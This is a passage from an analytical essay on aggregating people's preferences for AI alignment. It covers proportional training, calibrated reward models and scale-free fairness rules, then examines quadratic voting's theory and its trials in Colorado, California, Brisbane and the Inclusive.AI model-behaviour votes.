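| Child / PhD | Proportional (β = 0) | 76% | 14% |
| Child / PhD | DPO | 77% | 13% |
| Friendly / unfriendly | Proportional (β = 0) | 84% | 50% |
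| Friendly / unfriendly | DPO | 85% | 38% |

The win rates are against a randomly chosen film in the first test and against the original model in the others. In the film test, misreporting by one group raised the probability of its favourite by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under Nash learning and less than 0.1 under the new method at β = 1. However, the size limits were loose, averaging 19 per cent per film, while the true shares of 20 films must average 5 per cent.

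The language-model results are much weaker. In the colour test, 1,000 simulated people ranked ten colours, and the worst-served group got only 9 per cent of its share. Naming a colour at random would have done better, because it gives each colour a 10 per cent probability and therefore gives every group at least a tenth of its share. The training penalised the model for moving away from its original behaviour, which may explain part of the shortfall.

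In the two writing tests, the majority and minority were split 80 to 20, and GPT-4.1 wrote and classified the answers. Proportional training clearly helped only in the friendliness test. If the minority was the worse-served group, which seems likely given the high win rates, about 10 per cent of answers suited it in the friendliness test and 3 per cent in the other, compared with its proportional share of 20 per cent. Kim and colleagues call the results initial evidence and say that measuring shares in a language model's output is still an open problem.

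### Several reward models instead of one

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) preserves disagreement by keeping several weighted reward models. The collection is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the models that score one answer higher have a total weight equal to the share of people who prefer it. In the three-policy example, suppose each group has one reward model that ranks the policies as the group does. Giving the models for groups A, B and C weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 makes the collection perfectly calibrated.

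These models needn't correspond to real groups. Each of the two populations that Kim and colleagues couldn't tell apart would provide a calibrated collection for the same data, and Halpern and colleagues accept either collection.

A few models can represent a large population for the same reason a small opinion poll can. If a developer picked 25 people at random and used their rankings as reward models, the typical error in the estimated share of people who prefer one answer to another would be at most 10 percentage points, whatever the population's size. In practice nobody has complete rankings, so Halpern and colleagues train the models one at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones. This requires data on how many people chose each answer. Developers lose that information when they record only the majority's choice.

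The tests used reward models built on Llama 3 8B and four datasets of between 3,217 and 263,256 pairs. The preferences came from human annotators in three datasets and from model-based scores in the fourth. On average, between 63 and 84 per cent of annotators sided with the majority. Sets of two to four reward models matched the recorded splits better than any single model that always picks a side could, and the gains levelled off at about six models. This is a fairly weak comparison, since a single Bradley-Terry model can also predict that an answer has a 63 per cent chance of being preferred. But a language model trained to maximise that model's reward would still favour one answer.

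### Fairness without a common scale

Kim and colleagues count only people's favourites, and pairwise calibration counts only which of two answers each person prefers. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) uses more of each person's preferences without comparing utilities between people. The paper studies systems that act over time, and assumes that the developer knows each person's reward function but not its scale. A person's score for a policy is the fraction of all possible policies they like less, so doubling their rewards or adding a constant to them does not change the score.

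In the three-policy example, the possible lotteries form a triangle with X, Y and Z at its corners. A person's score for a lottery is the fraction of the triangle, by area, made up of lotteries they like less than that one. A policy is q-quantile fair if everyone's score for it is at least q.

Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always gives everyone a score of at least 1/e, about 37 per cent. The policy at the set's centre of gravity achieves this, because any flat cut through the centre of gravity of a convex shape leaves at least 1/e of its volume on each side. An algorithm can search for a policy with a higher minimum score. For the three policies, the best lottery is about 35 per cent X, 33 per cent Y and 32 per cent Z, which everyone prefers to 53 per cent of the alternatives. Group sizes do not affect this result, so the rule is a form of maximin that uses percentiles instead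 of utilities.

Group size does matter in the proportional veto core, another guarantee they adapt. Roughly, x per cent of people can veto x per cent of the policies. A coalition with a share s of the population can block a policy if its members all prefer every policy in some set that makes up more than 1 − s of the total. In the example, group C can rule out the tenth of lotteries its members like least, which guarantees them an expected utility of about 0.63. There is always at least one policy that no coalition can block. The algorithm finds one by letting each of n people in turn remove slightly less than 1/n of the original set.

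Alamdari and colleagues also adapted approval voting and the Borda count, and tested the rules on a simulated inspector who could monitor only one of five warehouses at a time. In one scenario, five people each cared about a different warehouse. With each person's results rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the geometric mean across the five was 0.54 for both Borda and the rule that maximises the lowest percentile, 0.22 for maximin with leximin tie-breaking, and 0.05 for maximising the sum.

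This comparison favours rules that ignore scale, because the researchers multiplied each person's penalties by a random factor, which affected the sum and maximin, and then removed the factor when they judged the results. If such differences in scale reflected real stakes, it would be right for the sum to include them. The methods are also far from ready for language models, because they need every person's reward function and don't yet scale beyond thousands of people, states and actions.

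### Different answers to the same question

If a model samples its answers in proportion to population shares, two people can ask the same question and get opposite replies, without either learning that people disagree. The answers match the population shares across all conversations, but each user gets a suitable one only by luck. In the three-policy example, proportional sampling gives a random user their favourite policy with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46 per cent, while always choosing X would give 60 per cent of users their favourite.

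Predicting events raises the same difficulty. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, a forecaster who predicts heads 60 per cent of the time is right 52 per cent of the time, while one who always predicts heads is right 60 per cent of the time. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) argues that a model should state the probabilities in its answer rather than vary its answers in proportion to them. An assistant could do the same with opinions by telling every user how people's views are divided.

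Halpern and colleagues reply that sampling is only one way to use their reward models. The system could show answers from all of them, merge those answers into one, or use the reward model that best fits a user's stated preference. They consider sampling especially useful for creative work, such as stories and images. They often prefer a neutral answer or a refusal on highly contested questions.

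This reply meets much of the objection, but it partly gives up on proportional influence. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between covering the defensible views, following a user's stated condition and matching population shares, and says each needs its own test. An answer that gives every view one paragraph treats a view held by 10 per cent of people the same as one held by 60 per cent. The paper also points out that a national average and an estimate for one age group are different targets, even if both come from the same poll. An assistant used around the world would have to choose among many such populations.

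### A share of harmful answers

In the friendliness test, a perfectly proportional model would be unfriendly in 20 per cent of its answers, mostly to people who wanted it to be friendly. The consequences would be worse if the minority wanted abuse or dangerous advice. If 1 per cent of people want abusive replies, exact proportionality would produce 10,000 of them in every million conversations. Pareto efficiency would do little to prevent this, because it rules out an answer only when everyone prefers a different one.

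Halpern and colleagues respond that a developer can remove extreme reward models without losing much calibration. They measure how often a reward model and a randomly chosen person rank a random pair of answers differently. Suppose a developer starts with a perfectly calibrated collection and removes every model whose disagreement rate is more than eleven times that of the most typical possible reward function. Their theorem implies that the removed models hold at most a tenth of the weight, and that the typical error afterward is at most 10 percentage points.

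But frequent disagreement doesn't show that a view is harmful. If all three pairs are equally common in the three-policy example, group A's ranking disagrees with a random user 27 per cent of the time and group C's 60 per cent of the time. A stricter filter that removed models with more than twice the lowest possible disagreement rate would remove group C's model, even though its members want only to avoid the policy that gives them nothing.

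The proportional veto works better because it gives power to the people a statement would hurt. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) describes a hypothetical language model that writes a neutral summary of a group's views 99 per cent of the time and insults a minority the other 1 per cent. Because the insults are such a small share of the possible statements, even a small minority can block them. By contrast, the paper argues that the voting rule in the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements for people who disagree, could select an insult if a slight majority preferred it to interchangeable neutral statements. The veto still depends on how often the model produces each kind of statement. If 30 per cent of its drafts insulted the minority, a group of 10 per cent could not block all the insults on its own.

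### Small groups with a lot at stake

Proportional shares are based on headcount, so they don't reflect how much more a decision matters to some people than to others. Suppose 99 users each gain 0.01 from brief answers, and one blind user gains 100 from detailed descriptions of images. If everyone must get the same style, choosing it at random in proportion to headcount gives an expected total gain of about 2, whereas always providing the descriptions gives 100. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship can lose almost all the achievable welfare this way, whatever fixed chance each person has of being chosen. On their four datasets, the loss was smaller where the average majority was larger.

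Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their axiom considers only each person's first choice, and they hope to include lower-ranked preferences in future. Their method already partly accounts for these preferences. Suppose ten equal groups have different favourites but share a second choice. Random dictatorship would never pick that second choice, but their method gives it a probability of 47 per cent, because 90 per cent of people prefer it to any given favourite.

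Rankings still don't show how much someone stands to lose. Alamdari and colleagues defend scale-free rules by arguing that there is no universal scale for comparing people's utilities and that behaviour alone can't supply one. They are right about the missing scale, but ignoring the strength of preferences isn't neutral. Counting each person equally gives the blind user's need no more weight than one other user's slight preference for brevity. A developer who knows about that need can first set a welfare floor that meets it, then use proportional shares only to choose among options above the floor.

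## Quadratic voting: the pricing rule and its trials in Colorado and California

A welfare floor helps the blind user only if the developer already knows about the need. Quadratic voting is meant to get that kind of information from voters by making them give something up for every vote they cast. Casella and Sanchez (2017), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, trace the underlying problem to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who argued in 1956 that an intense minority should be able to beat an indifferent majority but saw no practical way to identify such cases. Posner and Weyl (2015), in *Voting Squared*, add that existing safeguards for minorities, such as supermajority rules and rights enforced by judges, cause their own problems, including gridlock and corruption. They propose selling votes at a rising price instead.

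### Why the price is the square of the votes

Suppose a voter would gain u, measured in money, if one of two options won, and thinks that each extra vote has a probability p of changing the result. Buying v votes has an expected benefit of p·u·v and costs v². At the margin, a further vote is worth pu and costs 2v, so the voter stops buying at

v = pu/2.

Someone with twice as much to gain buys twice as many votes. If everyone has the same p, the votes for each option add up to p/2 times its supporters' total gain, so the option with the larger total gain wins. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's stake-weighted vote gives the same result, but quadratic voting doesn't require anyone to measure the stakes.

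In the three-policy example's choice between X and Y, each supporter of X has a stake of 1 and each supporter of Y has a stake of 7. If p is 2 per cent, each X supporter buys 0.01 votes and each Y supporter buys 0.07 (the model allows fractions). Y wins by 2.1 votes to 0.7, the same ratio as the total stakes of 210 and 70.

Other prices break this proportionality. If v votes cost v^a, the marginal vote costs a·v^(a−1), and the voter buys

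v = (pu/a)^(1/(a−1)).

With a cubic price (a = 3), votes rise only with the square root of u. Suppose each member of group B gained 5 from Y instead of 7. Their total gain of 150 would still be more than twice the 70 on the other side, but each would cast only 2.24 times as many votes as a supporter of X, and X would win by 70 to 67. As a rises, everyone buys close to one vote, and the result approaches that of an ordinary majority vote.

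Prices that rise too slowly have the opposite fault of giving people with large stakes too much influence. At a = 1.1, the power 1/(a−1) is 10, so someone with a stake of 10 buys 1,024 times as many votes as someone with a stake of 5. Bloomberg Businessweek's *A New Way of Voting That Makes Zealotry Expensive* argues that if 100 tokens bought 100 votes on one issue, highly opinionated voters would dominate too easily.

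Lalley and Weyl (2018) prove in *Quadratic Voting* that only under quadratic prices does the option with the larger total gain always win, for any number of voters, any gains and any shared value of p. Votes are proportional to gains only if the marginal price rises linearly, which requires a quadratic price.

### When voters don't share the same p

The derivation assumes that everyone has the same chance of changing the result. Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, drop this assumption and work out how rational voters would behave. In their model, each voter's gain or loss is an independent draw from one smooth distribution over a limited range. Voters know the distribution and their own value, but not each other's values. Lalley and Weyl also assume, mostly for mathematical convenience, that near a tie the outcome shifts gradually from one option to the other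 instead of jumping.

Lalley and Weyl measure inefficiency on a scale where 0 means always choosing the option with the larger total value, ½ is as good as tossing a coin, and 1 means always choosing the wrong option. They prove that expected inefficiency tends to 0 as the number of voters grows, in every equilibrium where people with the same value buy the same number of votes. They give the usual rate as 1/N for N voters, so doubling the electorate roughly halves the inefficiency.

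But p isn't the same for every voter. When the average value is zero, so that neither side has an expected lead, p varies little between voters and votes are nearly proportional to values. The number of votes each person buys falls with the fourth root of the electorate's size, so people in an electorate 10,000 times as large each buy about a tenth as many votes.

When one side is expected to lead, most people buy far fewer votes, in proportion to 1/N. If the range of near-ties is narrow enough, an "extremist" on the expected losing side, whose potential loss is almost the largest possible, can then buy enough votes to overturn the result alone. The leading side can't rule this out, because if its supporters bought so many votes that no opponent could profitably overturn the result, they would have no reason to buy that many. But if they bought too few, many opponents would find it worthwhile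 to overturn the result. The lead therefore settles where overturning it is just worthwhile for the most extreme opponents. The chance that such an extremist exists also falls in proportion to 1/N, so the theorem still holds.

The assumption of independent values is harder to accept. Like the similar assumption behind Armstrong and Mattei's results, it excludes blocs such as group C. It also excludes events that move many voters in the same direction. Lalley and Weyl cite approximate calculations in which uncertainty about the distribution and imperfectly rational voting rarely cause more than a small loss. In laboratory experiments, people didn't follow the equilibrium exactly, but their votes were roughly proportional to their values, with some noise.

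### Forerunners and Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments

Theodore Groves and John Ledyard proposed quadratic prices for collective decisions in 1977. Their scheme was for public goods that can be provided in any amount, such as parks, and it assumed that participants knew one another's preferences. In 1980, Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser gave the first version of the argument that only quadratic prices work. They also proposed a step-by-step procedure for people whose preferences are private, and conjectured that it would reach the best amount of the public good. Weyl's proposal, which covers choices between two options, dates to 2012, according to Posner and Weyl's *Quadratic voting and the public good*.

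An older scheme, named after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Groves, makes honesty the best strategy however many people take part. Everyone states how much they would gain from their preferred option, and the option with the larger total wins. Anyone whose statement changes the result pays the net loss this causes the others.

Suppose Ann would gain 5 if the city built a playground, while Ben and Cara would each gain 2 if it didn't. The playground wins by 5 to 4. Without Ann it would have lost, so she pays 4. Claiming a gain of 50 wouldn't change her payment, and claiming less than 4 would lose her the playground. If she really gained only 3, she could still win by exaggerating, but she would pay 4 for something worth 3 to her.

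The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves scheme fails if two people cooperate. If Ben and Cara each claim a gain of 100, the playground loses by 200 to 5. Either claim alone would defeat Ann, so neither person changes the result and neither pays anything. Under quadratic voting they would have to pay for every extra vote. Lalley and Weyl add that the scheme's payments can be large and unpredictable, which makes it hard to run without real money.

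The two schemes also collect money differently. No single user can change the result of the choice between X and Y, so nobody makes a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment, whereas every quadratic voter pays a little. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that divides each voter's payment equally among all the others. Since nobody gets any of their own payment back, the refunds don't affect how many votes people buy.

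### Money or voice credits

When people buy votes with money, the totals measure willingness to pay, which tracks utility only if a dollar is worth the same to everyone. Suppose members of group B are poorer, and a dollar matters four times as much to them. A stake of 7 is then worth only a quarter as many dollars to them, so each buys 1.75 votes for every vote an X supporter buys. On the same scale, Y's earlier win of 210 to 70 becomes a win for X of 70 to 52.5, though nobody's interest in the policies has changed.

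Equal budgets of voice credits remove the advantage of wealth, but they also discard information about how strongly people care. If the choice between X and Y is the only one on the ballot, people have no other use for their credits, so everyone spends the whole budget and X wins 70 to 30, just as under majority rule.

When a ballot has several issues, voters must decide how to divide their credits among them. Casella and Sanchez show that a voter who thinks every vote is equally effective on every issue does best by casting votes in proportion to the values at stake. With a budget of one credit, the number of votes cast on each issue is its value to the voter divided by the square root of the sum of all the squared values, as in the fixed budget that Flanigan and colleagues analyse.

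The same calculation works for a single ballot on X, Y and Z where people may cast votes for or against each policy. Adding the same number of votes to every policy changes nothing, so only how far each policy's utility lies above or below the voter's own average matters. If voters think every pair of policies is equally likely to tie, they cast votes in proportion to these centred utilities.

| | X | Y | Z |
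|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, centred utility | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Group A, votes per person | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 |
| Group B, centred utility | −3 | 4 | −1 |
| Group B, votes per person | −0.59 | 0.78 | −0.20 |
| Group C, centred utility | −0.67 | −1.67 | 2.33 |
| Group C, votes per person | −0.23 | −0.57 | 0.79 |
| Total votes of all 100 users | 22.5 | 17.9 | −40.4 |

X wins, although Y has the largest total utility. If each person's votes equalled their centred utilities, Y would win with 103 votes, against −37 for X and −67 for Z. The equal budget divides each B member's votes by 5.1 and each A member's by only 1.4, which erases the differences in intensity between people.

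Lalley and Weyl also state their theorem for voice credits, but they assume that society has distributed the credits fairly, and they measure the social optimum in credits. That makes a credit equally valuable to everyone by definition. So the theorem doesn't imply that the winning option has the largest total utility, and in this example the winner doesn't.

Voters can also gain by considering who is likely to win. Z is far behind, so members of group C do better to spend credits on the contest between X and Y than on Z, their favourite. Georgescu and colleagues prove that quadratic voting among several options can reward people for putting another option above their favourite, with or without a fixed budget. If all 100 users spend their credits only on the contest between X and Y, the result is again the same as in a 70 to 30 majority vote.

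Credits do more for minorities when the ballot covers separate issues. Suppose 10 people each have a stake of 10 in the first issue and 1 in the second, while 90 people on the opposite side each have stakes of 1 and 10. On the first issue the minority casts 9.95 votes and the majority 8.96, so the minority wins, as it should, because its total stake is 100 against the majority's 90. But if the 90 each had a stake of 1 in both issues, they would cast 64 votes on the first and win, even though the total stakes in it would still be 100 and 90. The minority's success depends on the majority caring more about another issue.

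### Spending bills in Colorado

In 2019, Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used quadratic voting to rank spending bills. They had about $40 million for more than 100 bills that would together have cost over $120 million (The Colorado Sun, 2019). The year before, each House Democrat had picked 15 bills, and many bills had finished with roughly the same support. Chris Hansen, who chaired the appropriations committee, hoped quadratic voting would produce clearer differences in support.

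Each of the 41 lawmakers received 100 tokens to spend on 107 bills. They could buy ten votes for one bill, five for each of four bills, or one for each of 100 bills. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, nobody spent all their tokens on one bill, and many people spread them thinly. A bill on equal pay for women came first by a wide margin, and Hansen saw a clear gap between the favourites and the rest.

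This shows that busy people can use the method and that it can separate bills that a simpler ballot left tied, but it is weak evidence that the resulting ranking was better. Nobody measured how much the lawmakers valued each bill, and Hansen told The Colorado Sun that many of the bills would undoubtedly have received money under any procedure. Senate Democrats ranked their favourite bills instead of using quadratic voting, partly because they worried about glitches in the new software. Rachel Zenzinger, Hansen's counterpart in the Senate, thought ranking had led to a similar outcome more simply. Party leaders then reconciled the two lists and found money for more than 40 bills, some of which had ranked low in both chambers.

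Two of the session's most important bills, which proposed referendums on sports betting and on ending taxpayer refunds, received few votes. Hansen thought his colleagues had sensibly saved their tokens because those bills would go ahead anyway. If so, the lawmakers voted rationally but didn't give every vote the same p. Their totals reflected both how much they cared about a bill and how doubtful its funding was, so a low total could mean that a bill was either unimportant or safe.

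Quadratic voting then spread within Colorado's government. RadicalxChange's chronology, *Quadratic Voting in Colorado*, lists agencies that used it from 2020 to set yearly goals and budgets. The foundation promotes the method and supplied some of the software. Both Democratic caucuses polled their members this way in 2021, 2022 and 2023, and Senate Republicans joined in 2022. The governor's office didn't adopt every result of the agencies' polls, which disappointed some participants.

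The legislature's quadratic voting polls ended because the votes were secret. Hansen had wanted anonymity so that colleagues couldn't pressure one another. The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that a conservative nonprofit sued the Democratic leaders of both chambers, and that Denver judge David Goldberg ruled in January 2024 that the system broke the state's open meetings law. Roberts, in *Lawmakers’ use of anonymous ‘quadratic voting’ system violates Colorado’s open meetings law*, quotes the judge as calling quadratic voting "a useful tool" and reports that he left lawmakers free to use it in the open. Roberts heads a transparency group that had opposed the secret polls.

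The Democrats replaced the polls that April with a survey in which each lawmaker picked a limited number of top bills under their own name. KUNC's *Colorado Democrats eliminate secrecy from bill ranking survey and reveal spending priorities* (2024) reports that a bill to buy cameras for detecting wildfires had died year after year without a public vote in the House, after ranking low in the secret poll. A low ranking didn't always stop a bill, since one for an "In God We Trust" licence plate ranked at the bottom and still became law. The ruling's reasoning applies to elected representatives, who must account to the public for their votes, but not to citizens voting on their own behalf.

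### Four propositions in California

Casella and Sanchez tested quadratic voting on real political questions and tried to measure its effect on welfare. In May 2016, they recruited 647 Californians online and asked how they would vote on four propositions being prepared for the November ballot. These would restore bilingual classes in schools, require the police to check immigration status, lengthen the time before teachers get tenure, and require a public vote on large infrastructure bonds. Each person also divided 100 points among the four propositions to show how important each one was to them.

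The researchers then randomly assigned people to one of two voting systems. Under storable votes, each person had one ordinary vote per proposition and one bonus vote to add wherever they liked. The quadratic version offered a choice of four sets of votes:

| Set | Number of votes | Weight of each | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Green | 3 | 1.2 | 4.3 |
| Yellow | 2 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
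| Red | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The squares in each set sum to nearly 4, so the sets approximate a budget of four credits, and participants don't have to square any numbers. To give the choices some consequence, the researchers promised $250 to an organisation working for any proposition that passed.

Both systems gave the same result as majority voting on all four propositions. The closest vote was on the immigration proposal, which failed by 136 to 130 under majority voting and by 124.6 to 124.4 under quadratic voting. Because a single set of results is weak evidence, Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 new electorates at random from each sample, letting the same person appear more than once, and counted the votes in each.

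They used the points to measure welfare and took tossing a coin for every proposition as the baseline. Each system's score is the share of the possible welfare gain over that baseline that it achieved. The table gives the results when people's actual votes decide the outcome. The last row covers only electorates where the minority won at least one proposition.

| | Storable votes | Quadratic voting |
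|---|---|---|
| Share of possible gain | 80% | 98% |
| Share under majority voting, same sample | 72% | 95% |
| Electorates with a minority victory | 35% | 35% |
| Of these, electorates where welfare fell | 28% | 36% |

Quadratic voting therefore captured about two thirds of the small gain that majority voting had missed. The two columns come from different people, so 98 per cent doesn't show that quadratic voting beats storable votes. None of the differences in average welfare was statistically significant. When Casella and Sanchez pooled the samples and simulated how people would vote under several rules of thumb, quadratic voting averaged 97 per cent, storable votes 94 and majority voting just under 90. Quadratic voting also produced a minority victory in 34 per cent of electorates, compared with 18 per cent for storable votes.

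People concentrated their votes too much. Forty per cent chose the single red vote, though it was the best choice in theory for only 24 per cent, given the points they had assigned. Adding an ordinary vote on each proposition, as storable votes do, made welfare losses less common. In the quadratic sample, minority victories fell from 35 to 22 per cent of electorates, and the share of those victories that lowered welfare fell from 36 to 17 per cent. Simulated voters who chose their set and propositions at random secured about as much welfare, on average, as majority voting.

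However, the measure of welfare favours quadratic voting. Everyone had 100 points, so someone facing deportation counted no more than someone with a mild opinion about bonds. Giving voters equal budgets of credits ignores the same differences between people, so the test couldn't detect the kind of loss that makes X beat Y in the three-policy example. The test shows that quadratic voting can improve on majority voting when everyone's concerns count equally in total, and that the improvement may be small when majority voting already works well.

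### A survey for councillors in Brisbane

Representatives can also use quadratic voting as a non-binding survey. Bassetti, Chen and Dias, in *Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?*, tested this in a pilot with the Gabba Ward in Brisbane, Australia. They recruited residents through an online voting portal with 1,456 registered users, about 500 of them active, and asked for their views on ten local policies. They randomly assigned each suburb either a quadratic survey or a Likert survey, which offers options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". City councillors then received a summary of results from one type of survey or the other.

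The researchers expected councillors who saw the quadratic results to follow residents' wishes more closely than those who saw the Likert results, but they detected no difference. On a scale from 0 to 1, each extra point of support among residents went with 0.74 more support among councillors in the quadratic group and 0.71 in the Likert group. Both slopes were significant only at the 10 per cent level.

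The pilot is too small to show that the two surveys are equally useful. It had data on about 25 councillors, and some may have just voted with their party. The positive slopes also don't show that either survey influenced anyone, because councillors may already have agreed with residents.

### Collusion

Because quadratic pricing makes each extra vote by the same person cost more, a group can save credits by splitting its votes among its members. Ten votes for a bill cost 100 credits if one person casts them, but 10 in total if ten people cast one each. If ten Colorado lawmakers each had a different favourite bill, each could give that bill ten votes by spending all their tokens on it. If they instead agreed to cast three votes each for all ten bills, every bill would get 30 votes and each lawmaker would have ten tokens left.

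The same thing can happen with money. In the choice between X and Y, suppose 13 supporters of X agree to act for their joint benefit. Each now counts the gains of all 13 and so buys 0.13 votes instead of 0.01. X's total rises from 0.7 to 2.26, just above Y's 2.1. Each member pays about 0.017 and gains 1, but total welfare falls by 140.

Such agreements are fragile if the ballot is secret. Each member would do better to promise 0.13 votes but buy only 0.01, and if two of the 13 do this, Y wins. Supporters of Y who suspect an agreement may also buy more votes, because they expect a closer contest. *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting* (Weyl, 2015) uses approximate calculations to examine collusion. Georgescu and colleagues describe the method as somewhat robust to certain forms of collusion, but still regard collusion as its most worrying weakness. Colorado's court ruling makes collusion harder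 for legislatures to prevent, because a public ballot lets colleagues check that everyone has kept a bargain.

Georgescu and colleagues also question the assumption that members of a group will make sacrifices for one another. Under their stricter definition, collusion must keep the total votes for each option unchanged, leave no member worse off and make at least one better off. Suppose Ann casts three votes on one issue and one on another, while Ben does the reverse. Each pays 10. If both cast two votes on each issue, the totals stay the same and each pays 8. Neither has to make a sacrifice, though each must trust the other to keep the bargain.

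The blog post *Collusion In Quadratic Voting* treats collusion as a bigger worry than rich people buying votes, since it remains a problem when everyone has the same number of points. In the comments on the forum post *quadratic voting and collusion*, one person asks how collusion differs from ordinary politics, in which a trade union and a civil rights movement may support each other's causes. Another replies that spreading votes to escape the quadratic price defeats the purpose of that price.

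Both have a point, but the bargain between a union and a civil rights movement can be normal and still do harm. Casella and Sanchez note that vote trading harms people outside the trade. In the Colorado example, the ten lawmakers could push out bills with wider support. Vote trading also favours people who can find and trust one another, and someone with several accounts could coordinate their votes without a partner. A well-organised minority would have more influence than its preferences justify, while the users in group C, who may never meet, would have less.

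### Wealth and legitimacy

The philosopher Ben Laurence and the economist Itai Sher object to buying votes with money on two grounds. Their utilitarian argument is that quadratic voting does better than majority rule when people's preferences are unrelated to their wealth, but may do worse when rich and poor want different things. Suppose a policy gives 80 poor people a gain of 1 each and 20 rich people a loss of 2 each, and a dollar matters four times as much to the poor. The policy raises total utility by 40, and majority rule would adopt it. Under quadratic voting with money, if the rich cast one vote per unit of utility, the poor cast only a quarter of a vote, so the policy loses by 40 votes to 20.

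Their other argument concerns legitimacy and would apply even if the vote always selected the option with the largest total. They hold that political institutions must give citizens an equal opportunity to influence public decisions, and that any vote-buying scheme will struggle to do so while wealth is unequal. A poor voter who loses to a rich one has reason to resent the procedure as well as the result.

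Lalley and Weyl accept that using real money may be unjust in most societies, which is one reason they work with voice credits. Voice credits answer the objection about wealth and give everyone the same formal power. But they also remove the comparison of intensity between people, which was a large part of the case for quadratic voting. A designer could try to keep that comparison by giving more credits to people with larger stakes, but would then have to measure those stakes, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey's proposal requires.

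### Intense preferences that harm others

The rule gives strong preferences more weight, whatever their content. In a passage that Posner quotes on his blog, the economist Tyler Cowen says he fears intense minorities more than he trusts them. He expects that groups who can gain power by buying votes will have a reason to become more intense. Lalley and Weyl's model can't show whether this would happen, because it treats people's values as fixed before the vote.

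Matt Prewitt, the president of RadicalxChange, told The Colorado Sun that the pricing rule gives fanatics less influence overall. Someone who spends 100 tokens on a single issue gets ten votes, while someone who spreads them evenly across 100 issues gets 100. Prewitt also argued that a minority suffering under a majority's rule ought to be able to express a strong opinion about it.

Prewitt's reply applies to credits but much less to money, since a rich fanatic can buy many votes on one issue and still afford votes on others. Even with credits, a fanatic may not mind giving up influence on every other issue. If 10 people care only about banning a harmless custom, and 90 others mildly object to the ban but care more about other issues, the ban can pass. The pricing rule treats those 10 people the same as 10 others who care just as much about keeping a custom of their own. To protect the second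 group from the first, a designer has to keep some questions off the ballot.

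## Quadratic against token-weighted voting: Inclusive.AI and blockchain organisations

Researchers have also tested quadratic voting as a way to decide how AI models should behave. On the website Inclusive.AI, people discuss how a model should behave and then vote on changes to it. Tanusree Sharma and colleagues built the site with a grant from OpenAI, according to Penn State's *Democratic approach to challenge, improve AI tools*. The site's voting system comes from decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members vote with tokens on how to run shared funds or software. The votes are recorded on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls.

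The trials combined two voting methods with two ways of handing out tokens. Under quadratic voting, each person gave an option votes equal to the square root of the number of tokens they put on it. Under the other method, which the researchers call weighted or ranked voting, every token counted as one vote. Participants could split their tokens among the options under both methods. Either everyone received the same number of tokens, or a fifth of the participants received 80 per cent of them, to imitate the influence of early adopters.

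In the 20/80 version, each favoured participant has 16 times as many tokens as each of the others. Quadratic voting reduces this advantage to 4 to 1, because the number of votes is the square root of the tokens spent. If everyone puts all their tokens on one option, the favoured fifth casts 80 per cent of the votes under weighted voting and still casts half under quadratic voting.

### A vote on describing political videos

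In *Aligning AI with Public Values*, Sharma, Potter and colleagues recruited 114 American users of generative AI. The participants read GPT-4's interpretation of a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate and discussed it, first with a chatbot and then with one another. They then voted on four options: keep the current model, provide more specific facts, add a feedback loop for users, or analyse the speakers' emotions. The system assigned each person at random to one of the four conditions, with 27 to 30 people in each.

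The table shows the average share of tokens that participants put on each option, and their average satisfaction with the voting process on a scale from 1 to 5. The shares add up to less than 100 per cent, presumably because some people left tokens unused.

| Condition | Keep model | More facts | Feedback loop | Emotions | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal tokens | 8% | 43% | 15% | 26% | 3.89 |
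| Quadratic, 20/80 | 12% | 33% | 22% | 31% | 4.17 |
| Weighted, equal tokens | 12% | 39% | 19% | 29% | 3.96 |
| Weighted, 20/80 | 14% | 40% | 19% | 24% | 3.93 |

"More facts" led in all four conditions, but its lead in the quadratic 20/80 condition was only 2 points, which could easily be chance with 30 people. These averages count every participant equally, so they aren't the vote totals. In a 20/80 condition, about six people held most of the tokens, and their choices could have produced a different winner.

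Sharma and colleagues conclude that the voting method significantly influences outcomes, but the same option led in all four conditions, which is poor evidence for that. Their results on how the process felt to participants are clearer. Quadratic voting reduced worries about unexpected results by 0.48 points, and equal tokens reduced them by 0.40. Equal tokens also raised perceived political equality by 0.81 points. Because that effect comes from how the researchers distributed the tokens, it would be a reason for equal budgets under any voting method. Overall satisfaction, however, was highest in the quadratic 20/80 condition and nearly identical in the other three.

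The researchers also state that quadratic voting gave marginalised people significantly more influence than one person, one vote. The trial can't support this claim, because none of its conditions used one person, one vote. It also didn't measure how much each person would gain from each option, so nobody can say which method produced the most welfare.

### A vote on stereotypes in images

A second experiment was about how an image generator should handle stereotypes. Given the prompt "A nurse helping a CEO", OpenAI's DALL·E had drawn the nurse as a woman and the CEO as a man. *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2026) reports votes by 177 people on whether to keep the model as it was, use additional information about the user, track and apply the user's preferences, or add specific flags or tags to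 requests. The first round had 102 participants from countries such as Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and Nigeria, and the second had 75 blind people in the United States.

In the first round, tracking preferences received the largest average share of tokens in all four conditions. In the second, flags and tags led in three conditions, but tracking preferences led by 38 per cent to 22 per cent under ranked voting with unequal tokens. Only 18 people were in that condition, so the different result there may be due to chance.

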